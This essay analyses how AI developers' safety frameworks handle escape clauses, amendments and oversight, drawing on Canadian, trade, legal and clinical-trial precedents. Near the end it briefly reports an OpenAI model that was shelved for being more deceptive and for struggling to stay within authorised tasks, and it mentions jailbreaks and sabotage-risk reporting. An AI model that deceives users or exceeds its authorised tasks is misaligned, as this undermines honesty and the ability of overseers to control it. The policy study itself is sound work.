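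Those troubles were real, but the EU had originally suspended its rules because of a severe downturn, and its economy was growing in 2022. The suspension lasted about two years longer than the Commission's own main test supported. The EU then resumed enforcing its rules, and in July 2024 it opened deficit procedures against seven countries. Its reformed rules limit any new general suspension to one year, which ministers can extend by up to a year at a time.

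Uses of Canada's section 33 cannot be compared with stated grounds because the section contains none. Jean Chrétien, the federal justice minister who helped negotiate it, told Parliament in 1981 that legislatures were unlikely to use it except in non-controversial circumstances. Alberta's premier, Peter Lougheed, who had insisted on having the clause, wanted it for major questions of public policy. Supporters of each man could later claim to know the clause's true purpose.

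The five-year limit has proved weak. Excluding the blanket override Quebec applied to all its laws in the early 1980s, fourteen overrides have lasted long enough to come up for renewal. Quebec renewed eleven of them at least once, and no other legislature renewed any. Four of those eleven protect pension laws from 1986 and had each been renewed seven times by 2025.

Expiry dates worked better when people still objected to the override. In 1988 Quebec used the notwithstanding clause to keep restrictions on English shop signs, which caused an outcry in the rest of Canada. When the override came up for renewal in 1993, a United Nations committee had just criticised the law, and Quebec rewrote it to comply with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

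Most declarations under section 33 attract little attention. About half of the override bills introduced since 2018 passed with minimal debate, often in under a week. In CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*, law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron said governments had long avoided the clause for fear of political damage, and used it more once somebody had broken the taboo. He also objected to Quebec's premier renaming it the "parliamentary sovereignty clause", because the new name hides that the clause suspends rights.

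The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on the clause again on 27 November 2026, in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*. The case concerned Bill 21, Quebec's ban on religious symbols for teachers and some other public employees. Quebec had invoked section 33 in 2019, before any court had ruled on the law, and renewed the override in 2024. Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used the power validly.

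The judges disagreed about what limits the power, according to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Three thought a legislature need only follow the correct form. Three others thought there were also limits of substance, and that a legislature could not use the clause to extinguish a right permanently. On their view, endless renewal might eventually become unlawful. The seventh left the question open, so neither view won a majority. Quebec must next decide in 2029 whether to renew.

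Four judges also thought that a court may declare that a law infringes rights even while an override keeps the law in force. Voters and legislators would then know about the infringement when the override came up for renewal. The Court issued no declaration in this case. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the four judges' view is binding, since on his reading only one of them directly addressed the question. Nine judges will hear a Saskatchewan appeal on the point in March 2027. A Senate bill would set a procedure for the federal Parliament to use the clause, which it has never done. The bill passed second reading ten days before the ruling, according to Western Standard's *Senator pushes ahead with bill to restrict notwithstanding clause*.

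### Why a costly exit can make an agreement last

Governments give up little when they use Section 33, but a fair amount when they use trade safeguards. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled governments that trade with each other repeatedly. Each faces domestic pressure for protection that varies unpredictably and that its partner cannot observe directly. Rosendorff and Milner found that an escape clause can make an agreement easier to reach and more durable, provided that governments must give something up to use it.

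Suppose keeping a trade agreement alive is worth 8 to each of two governments. In an ordinary year, a government would gain 3 by raising tariffs. One year in ten, at random, domestic pressure raises that gain to 12. Without an override clause, a government keeps the agreement in ordinary years but breaks it when this pressure hits, because 12 is more than 8. At least one of the two governments faces such pressure in 19 percent of years, so the agreement lasts about five years on average.

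If the agreement includes an exit that costs 5, a government in a bad year pays to use it and comes out 7 ahead with the agreement intact. In an ordinary year, the exit costs more than the 3 the government would gain by raising tariffs, so it keeps them low. At a price below 3, both governments would use the exit every year and the agreement would be worthless. At a price above 8, a government under heavy pressure would rather break the agreement than pay. Since only a government in real difficulty would pay 5, its partner also has reason to expect it to return to low tariffs.

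There is some evidence for the theory. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt studied antidumping laws, which let a government impose duties on goods that foreign firms sell unfairly cheaply. They found that countries able to use such laws were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. They tried to correct statistically for the possibility that governments keener on trade were also keener to pass these laws, but such corrections can only partly rule it out.

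Antidumping measures are easier to use than safeguards because the government owes no compensation and can single out one country's exporters. WTO members have opened more than ten antidumping investigations for every safeguard investigation. People will rarely use a carefully designed override if they have an easier way to get what they want, as an AI developer always does if it can rewrite its own policy.

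### What the AI clauses leave out

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) contained a demanding escape clause. A developer could continue scaling its models if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included, and keep testing its models for dangerous capabilities.

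The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. METR wanted the statement to make clear that the catastrophic risks were immediate and came partly from the developer's own systems. Few companies would want to make such a declaration, and METR expected developers to work on their safeguards partly to avoid it. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the declaration is the penalty for using the clause. METR did not list the general public as a recipient, but the statement would probably not stay private for long.

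| Clause | Declaration | Time limit | Return to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | The developer tells staff, board and authorities that its scaling is no longer safe | None | None, beyond working for limits on everyone |
| Anthropic's RSP version 2, 2024 | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk from AI systems, including its own | None | None |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause, 2025 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment | None announced | None announced |
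| Current RSP | Anthropic explains in a risk report why it went ahead despite high risk | None, though it publishes new reports every three to six months | No suspended duty to restore |

The clauses are strongest on declaration and weakest on the later steps. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to stay more protective than the careless rival. If that rival later improves, this condition could make OpenAI strengthen its safeguards again, as long as the company keeps applying it. But if the rival has published its model's weights, it can't take them back, so the reason for the adjustment may never disappear. An override with no expiry date then becomes, in effect, an amendment.

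Northmoor could easily limit overrides by promising that each one covers a single named model and lapses after ninety days unless the board publishes new evidence for renewing it. Canada's experience suggests that renewal should be harder than the first use, or at least that an outsider should report on whether the grounds still exist. Otherwise the board may renew out of habit.

The current RSP no longer implies that Anthropic must pause regardless of what its rivals do, so in most situations going ahead suspends no commitment. The company still publishes recommendations for how the whole industry should keep risks low. Readers can compare its conduct with these recommendations, but Anthropic has not promised to follow them if other developers don't.

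### Invoking the clause or revising the policy

Anthropic could have kept its old policy and waited until it had to invoke the escape clause. Karnofsky, who led the revision, says this would not obviously have been wrong, but he preferred to revise the policy for several reasons.

One of his reasons was that staff needed to know which plan to follow. Anthropic's new roadmap sets safety goals that the company thinks it can achieve, while the old policy required whatever would make the risk low, including some protections he thought nobody could build in time. If managers had told everyone to ignore the old safeguards and work from the roadmap, keeping the old text would have achieved little. He also thought the old policy was distorting risk assessments every day, and that a change made at the last possible moment, which might come soon, would look worse than one made on principle.

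Karnofsky's other main reason was that he expects invoking the clause to cause no useful public alarm, contrary to what many people imagine. A company would probably invoke it before it could prove any danger, so he thinks the announcement would worry nobody and lead to no action. He also expects that other developers would learn they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He now considers METR's wording about immediate and unacceptable risks too strong.

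The government cases partly support him. In 2022 Ontario used section 33 to ban a strike by education workers. The workers struck anyway, other unions threatened to join them, and the province repealed the law eleven days after passing it. That use of section 33 caused alarm because it immediately hurt an organised group. It is the only one of the dozen uses since 2018 that a government repealed under public pressure. An AI developer's override would spread an uncertain risk thinly over everyone, so a similar response is less likely.

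But his prediction remains untested, since Anthropic replaced its clause without ever invoking it. The audience also matters, because the employees, board members and officials METR lists could act without any public panic. Some employees were evidently paying attention, since they signed the July 2026 petition.

A visible override is also useful even if it alarms no one. It leaves the old standard in place, so anyone can see how far the company has departed from it and ask when the company will return to it. It applies to one model on one date, and the company has to give its reasons while the evidence is fresh. A revision changes the standard itself. Even if the revision is candid, as Anthropic's largely was, later readers will compare the company's conduct with the new text, and the company won't need to give a special explanation each time a later release falls short of the old one.

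Karnofsky's objection to the wording is easier to meet than his objection to keeping two plans. A company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous should not announce that catastrophe is imminent, but it could state that it can no longer rule out a named danger, that its policy calls for a particular safeguard, and that it is going ahead without that safeguard until a set date. That statement would be accurate while the evidence was unclear, and regulators would not need to be alarmed before they could act on it.

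The problem with having two plans is harder to solve. If a safeguard is years away, a ninety-day override will need repeated renewal, like the overrides in Quebec's pension laws, and staff will reasonably treat the exception as the rule. Overrides suit a safeguard that is late or an emergency that will pass. When a company no longer expects to meet a requirement, it is more honest to amend the requirement and argue for the change openly than to suspend it with no plan to reinstate it.

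## Amending and withdrawing a commitment

Arguing openly for an amendment is honest, but it is also tempting whenever it costs less than an override. In the running example, Northmoor's chief executive gains 4 from a release, and the ideal price of an override is also 4. Suppose she could instead get the board to amend the thirty-day rule at a cost to herself of only 1. She would then never use the escape clause and would release whenever x is above −3, which would lower the expected value from 1.125 to about 0.84. With a temptation of 8 and an override price of 8, the same amendment would lower it from 1.125 to about −0.41. The harm would also outlast the current model, because the weaker rule would apply to the next one.

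One weakness in Anthropic's rules is that the board can remove a veto held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if the company goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, can propose changes to it, which the board approves. The board has to consult the trust but does not need its consent, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. A board that expected the trust to refuse could therefore amend the approval rule first, though Anthropic has not done this.

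### Making a rule harder to weaken

A *notice period* delays an amendment. If Northmoor must publish a change ninety days before it takes effect, the chief executive gains nothing by asking for one on day ten of a thirty-day test. Similarly, under the US Constitution, a change to legislators' pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives. The drawback is that a company must keep following a rule for ninety days after discovering that it is wrong. Notice also does little to stop a developer that expects to reach a threshold next year, because it can amend the rule this year, but an early change at least gives people time to object.

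Northmoor could also let its board strengthen a rule alone but require an outsider's consent to weaken it. Someone would then have to decide which changes weaken a rule, which can be hard. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The February text covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May text lowers the threshold by also covering weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, but raises it by requiring that the model be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Zhu, whose study of revisions appears below, found that 54 of 306 changes to existing commitments both strengthened and weakened them. He counted all 54 as weakenings, and a company could adopt the same default.

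Making a rule hard to weaken also discourages experiments. Suppose a new safeguard has a 60 percent chance of being worth 1 a year and a 40 percent chance of losing 2 a year, and Northmoor would learn which after one year. Trying the safeguard would be worth 2.2 over five years if Northmoor could then drop a bad one, but −1 if it could never drop it, in which case Northmoor would not try it.

An *expiry date* allows a company to make a firmer promise for a shorter time. Northmoor might agree not to change its rule for eighteen months, after which the rule lapses unless the board renews it. The date of the board's review would then be set in advance, not chosen because a model was waiting. Near the end of the term, however, a chief executive whose model might not meet the rule could wait a few weeks for it to lapse. Northmoor could avoid this by putting the expiry date on amendments instead,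 so that a weaker text lapses after a year and the old one returns unless the board votes to keep the weaker one.

The cheapest remedy, requiring little more than staff time, is an *itemised change list* that shows which commitments changed and whether each became stronger or weaker. It doesn't block any change, but it makes it harder to weaken a rule quietly. A company could still comply in form only, by listing every trivial edit and leaving readers to find the changes that matter.

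### What Anthropic replaced in February 2026

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were late. But the commitment had an escape clause in case rivals were careless, and Anthropic could amend the policy at any time.

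Anthropic's models were close to one of the policy's triggers when the company rewrote it. The old version required Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The case had to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect without that threshold.

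| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without adequate safeguards | Ruled out, apart from the escape clause | Possible, if Anthropic explains why the benefits justify the risks |
| Safeguards for future models | Escalating levels, the higher ones largely undefined | Company plans, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the industry |
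| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Internal oversight | A responsible officer and a channel for staff to report breaches | Kept |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Mostly about particular models | A risk report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

The company also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why, as Williams and Freund noted.

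Anthropic said the old policy had led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. It had also hoped to use the thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but this largely failed because tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

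Anthropic could have avoided the problem by keeping the language about pausing but defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the intended spirit of the policy. That choice counts in its favour, since few outsiders would have noticed that the language had become meaningless.

### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky expected Anthropic's rewrite of its policy to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described it as a move away from the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". He prefers ambitious but achievable targets.

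Suppose, for example, that by working harder, a security team can raise its chance of meeting an easy target from 95 to 99 percent, a hard one from 40 to 80 percent, and a nearly impossible one from 0 to 1 percent. The hard target gives the team by far the most reason to work harder. ASL-3 was probably a target of this kind, because Anthropic met it, but only with great effort.

The early record of the new goals is mixed. By 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Both goals were plainly achievable but not very ambitious. A harder goal was to match or beat the participants in its bug bounty programme at finding *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027. According to its *Frontier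 Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded on 6 October, though Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

The larger objection is that a target based on what a company can achieve may not make its models safe. If capabilities grow faster than safeguards, Anthropic could meet every goal on its roadmap while the risk rises. The old policy called for a pause in that situation, whereas the new one calls for a candid report. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and argued that it depends mainly on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. He overstates this a little, since the company did commit to maintaining its ASL-3 protections and publishing reports. But his description fits the roadmap, where Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply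 because the company cannot meet it.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of that commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Anthropic would not face the same reaction if it admitted high risk in a report and justified going ahead. But they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections and had become the only frontier developer to explain in a structured way why it goes ahead with its models, including some it uses only internally. They wanted more outside review because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

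Their verdict depends partly on their view that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Someone who thought the old commitment had even a one in four chance of holding would see its removal as a much larger loss. Mowshowitz adds that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, which raises a question of legitimacy as well as design.

### Later versions and a first test

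Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, partly to reword the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand external review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewers.

Version 3.4 both tightened and loosened Anthropic's disclosure commitments. Anthropic must now disclose when it has redacted something from a public report. But it no longer has to share fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and may limit them to 200 employees. Anthropic said it had to protect some highly sensitive information as the company grew. As a result, fewer employees can object if the public version leaves out something important, and the policy relies on employees to raise such objections.

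According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, the most serious trigger in its policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

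Under the old policy, a similar finding about a model could have led to a pause. The current policy calls for ambitious security research, centralised records of AI development, systematic alignment assessments and an externally reviewed risk report. It requires a delay only if one of the conditions about rivals also applies. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

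The determination gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that the threat of a pause had distorted risk assessments. With no automatic pause at stake, Anthropic declared the threshold met on uncertain evidence and partly on a forecast. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and hiding a known risk from investors could have had legal consequences. METR had also just published its own findings. These circumstances may have mattered more than the policy change.

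Anthropic may soon amend the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing a TechCrunch report, said the company was considering an update to preserve human control over frontier development. That purpose suggests a stronger policy, but outsiders will need to compare the old and new texts to check.

### How much revision goes unannounced

Anthropic publishes a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, for most revisions of its policy, but did not for version 3.0. The policy's changelog called that version a comprehensive rewrite and referred readers to the announcement. Version 3.4, a much smaller revision, came with a numbered list of five changes.

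Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) measured how much such accounts leave out. He collected the public versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that have one. Seven had published more than one version, and he traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He called a change material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who was responsible, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but renumbering a paragraph did not.

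For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. Some accounts mentioned the right group of commitments without saying how they had changed. Zhu's strict measure counts such changes as silent, while his lenient measure counts a change as silent only if the account did not point to it at all.

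Eight of the twelve pairs came with a published account of the changes. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 percent) counted as silent under the strict measure and 118 (30 percent) under the lenient one. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published no account of the changes in any of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
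|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first to second version | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |

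Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments in version 3.0, but did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Its second framework contained only a discretionary clause about outside testing, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

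Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting each of those as a strengthening would lower the share to about 48 percent. The count also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to pause.

Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs, the exception being Anthropic's first revision. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have built, so the difference does not necessarily mean that companies hide bad news. Either way, a reader who relies on the changelog gets too favourable a picture.

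The study's main limitation is that no second human coded the data. Zhu wrote the rules, made the first decisions with help from a Claude model, and settled the disputed cases himself. The independent checks also came from Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study. These checks agreed well on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but less well on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, which the strict rate depends on. On a sample of fifty commitments, the two checking models put the strict rate at 52 and 55 percent, against Zhu's 58. The exact figures are uncertain by at least several points, but the broad finding held up.

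The method also makes silence look more common when one section contains many separate commitments. Counting whole sections instead lowers the rates to 49 and 20 percent. Zhu also did not compare AI developers with other industries, so the study cannot show whether AI developers are unusually bad at explaining revisions.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. According to Zhu, they observed that without changelogs an outsider cannot tell whether a developer has adapted its framework or weakened it, and they itemised the changes for two developers.

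In Zhu's results, accounts that listed more separate items tended to omit fewer changes, while longer accounts were only slightly better than short ones. With only eight pairs, both patterns are weak. Zhu also traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had described as mostly clarification. The redline marked all five material changes, but the written summaries omitted two of them on the strict measure.

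### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, within thirty days of making a material change, to publish the new text and a justification. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

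New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Her office announced that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the framework, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

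California's rule does little to stop developers from weakening their commitments. A developer that breaks its framework risks a fine, but one that weakens the framework first does not, as long as it publishes a justification within thirty days. The public may therefore learn the reason only after the weaker rule is in use. The fine is also small. $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any large developer, which the law defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

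A developer can also keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious promises. Anthropic maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes alongside the RSP, so violating the RSP would not necessarily violate California's law. The framework's itemised changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can no longer check the changelog against them.

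Neither California nor the EU requires developers to list every material change. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but the rates show no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each changed commitment and the direction of the change. The EU's AI Office would be well placed to check these lists, since it already receives signatories' updates.

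### Delays that no commitment clearly required

While the written commitments became looser, two developers held back in ways those commitments did not clearly require. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

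In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models while its safety measures caught up.

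Anthropic is also trying out a waiting rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

These decisions show that developers sometimes hold back without a binding rule, but they are weak evidence that developers don't need one. Without a commitment, Northmoor's chief executive, tempted by 4, still holds a model back whenever x is below −4, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. A binding rule matters in the 25 percent of cases where x is between −4 and 0, when a release would harm the world but still benefit her. The delays of 2026 may not have been such cases, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and Anthropic would be among the first to suffer if somebody stole its weights.

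The delays may also have done less for safety than their length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay can therefore use up much of a company's lead while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

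Amodei's essay includes one conditional promise to stop altogether. He believes that people can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The trigger is a change in Anthropic's own belief, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has happened unless the company tells them.

Outsiders would also struggle to verify the delays. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its October filing for investors provides a partial check. In it, the company disclosed that it would delay training a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The filing shows that Anthropic chose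 the delay before announcing that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the delay was not a response to that finding.

Anthropic could make future delays easier to check by giving an outside evaluator its training schedule before changing it. It could also publish the security and alignment tests that the next model must pass before training starts, so that the end of a delay doesn't depend only on the company's own judgment that it has done enough.

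For the 14-day rule, an evaluator would need records of how staff used the new model. Anthropic already plans to centralise the records of its critical AI development work, so an evaluator could check a sample of them to see whether projects labelled as safety research were really about safety. For OpenAI, an evaluator would need to compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November. If OpenAI shared both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, the evaluator could tell whether the company had improved the model or relaxed the standard.

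## Who may invoke, approve and contest an override

An outside evaluator who finds that a developer has relaxed a safety standard cannot make the company restore it. A commitment's value depends on who can declare that its trigger is met, invoke an override, approve the override, amend the commitment's text, or object to any of these decisions.

### Why one person should not hold all five

At Northmoor, a safety officer might declare that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The chief executive might then ask to release it on day ten, and the board would approve or refuse. Amending the thirty-day rule requires an outsider's consent, and staff can take objections to a director who had no part in the decision.

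Suppose instead that the chief executive also decides whether the trigger is met. Even an ideal override penalty then fails to restrain her, because she incurs it only if somebody has declared the trigger met, and she can avoid it by declaring nothing and releasing the model. With a temptation of 4 and the ideal penalty, also 4, the expected value to the world falls from 1.125 to 0.625, the same as with no commitment. With a temptation of 8 and a penalty of 8, it falls from 1.125 to −0.875.

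Dividing the powers also has a drawback, because each extra approver can block justified overrides as well as unjustified ones. Suppose a single approver accepts 80 percent of justified overrides and 30 percent of unjustified ones. If three such approvers judge independently and must all agree, they accept 51 percent of justified overrides and about 3 percent of unjustified ones. But if all three rely on the same report by the same staff, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the figures will stay close to 80 and 30 percent and the extra approvers will do little for Northmoor except delay its decisions.

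Expertise is harder to divide than authority, because the people who understand a model best usually built it. Many of them also own shares in the company. An outside trustee has no such stake but may have only a few days to learn what the staff have known for months.

Speed matters most when somebody needs to stop a release, so Northmoor could let any one of several people halt it immediately but require several to agree before it goes ahead. Anthropic's RSP has one rule of this kind. If a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each trigger an outside review by judging that the report's public version leaves out too much.

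### Promises that bind only if the promisor chooses

An *illusory promise*, in contract law, sounds like a commitment but binds the promisor only if he later chooses to be bound. In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a creditor got a debtor's wife to guarantee her husband's debt by promising to hold the note, rather than collect on it, "until such time as I want my money". He waited two years, but New York's highest court refused to enforce the guarantee because he had been free to demand payment at any time. Similarly, a developer that holds back a model has not shown that its policy obliged it to.

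Courts often uphold a promise that depends on the promisor's own judgement, as long as he has to judge honestly. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could find tenants on leases that satisfied him. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing. California's Supreme Court disagreed, because the developer had to assess the leases in good faith. He could withdraw if the leases honestly dissatisfied him, but not because he had found cheaper land. When a condition concerns something like mechanical performance, courts often ask instead whether a reasonable person would be satisfied.

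Under a good-faith standard, Anthropic's executives could not decline to "determine" that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research if they believed it had. A reasonable-person standard would be stricter, because it would depend on whether the evidence would convince a sensible outsider. This would help with honest but biased estimates, which would satisfy a good-faith standard.

American courts have also considered promises that one side can amend. In *Dumais v. American Golf* (2002), a federal appeals court held that an employer's agreement to arbitrate disputes was illusory because the employer could change it at will. The same year, in *In re Halliburton*, the Texas Supreme Court upheld a similar agreement. Halliburton could not apply amendments to disputes it already knew about, and had to give ten days' notice before ending the scheme.

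An AI developer could copy Halliburton's limit by promising that no amendment will apply to a model already in testing. It could still correct a bad rule for later models, but could not change the rule so that the model in testing passes. Most safety frameworks are probably not contracts, because nobody clearly gives the developer anything in return, so a court might never apply these tests to them. The tests are still useful for checking whether a framework commits its developer to anything.

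### How medical trials divide the powers

Clinical trials have divided these powers for decades. A *data monitoring committee* is a group of independent doctors and statisticians who examine a trial's results while it is running. The sponsor normally doesn't see the comparison between treatments, so it cannot adjust the trial to favor the result it wants. *Stopping boundaries*, fixed in advance, set how strong the evidence of benefit or harm must be at each review before the committee considers ending the trial.

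The boundaries are strict because repeated looks at the data make false alarms more likely. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5 percent level wrongly finds an effect 5 percent of the time, but at least one of five tests on accumulating data does so about 14 percent of the time. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming method therefore requires a result 4.56 standard errors from zero at the first of five reviews, but only 2.04 at the last.

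Repeated testing by an AI developer can make a dangerous model look safe. If staff can keep retesting until the model passes, one with a 20 percent chance of passing a test by luck has a 67 percent chance of passing within five independent attempts. An outside committee could prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and seeing every result.

Committees treat stopping boundaries as guidance and sometimes depart from them. The Women's Health Initiative, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave oestrogen or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had hysterectomies, mainly to test whether the hormone prevented heart disease. By late 2003, the results had not crossed any of these boundaries, but oestrogen did not seem to protect the heart and was causing about 12 extra strokes a year per 10,000 women.

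Some members of the monitoring board wanted to stop the trial, while others wanted to continue and tell the participants about the risk. The decision went to NIH, which ended the treatment in February 2004, about a year early, reasoning that healthy women in a study should not face a higher risk of stroke without a benefit to the heart. Because everyone knew the boundaries, NIH had to explain why it was stopping before the results had crossed one.

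A committee can also keep a trial going when the early results look decisive. In AML12, a British leukaemia trial, a fifth course of chemotherapy seemed at first to roughly halve the odds of death. The committee thought this was too good to be true and let the trial continue. The benefit disappeared as more results came in.

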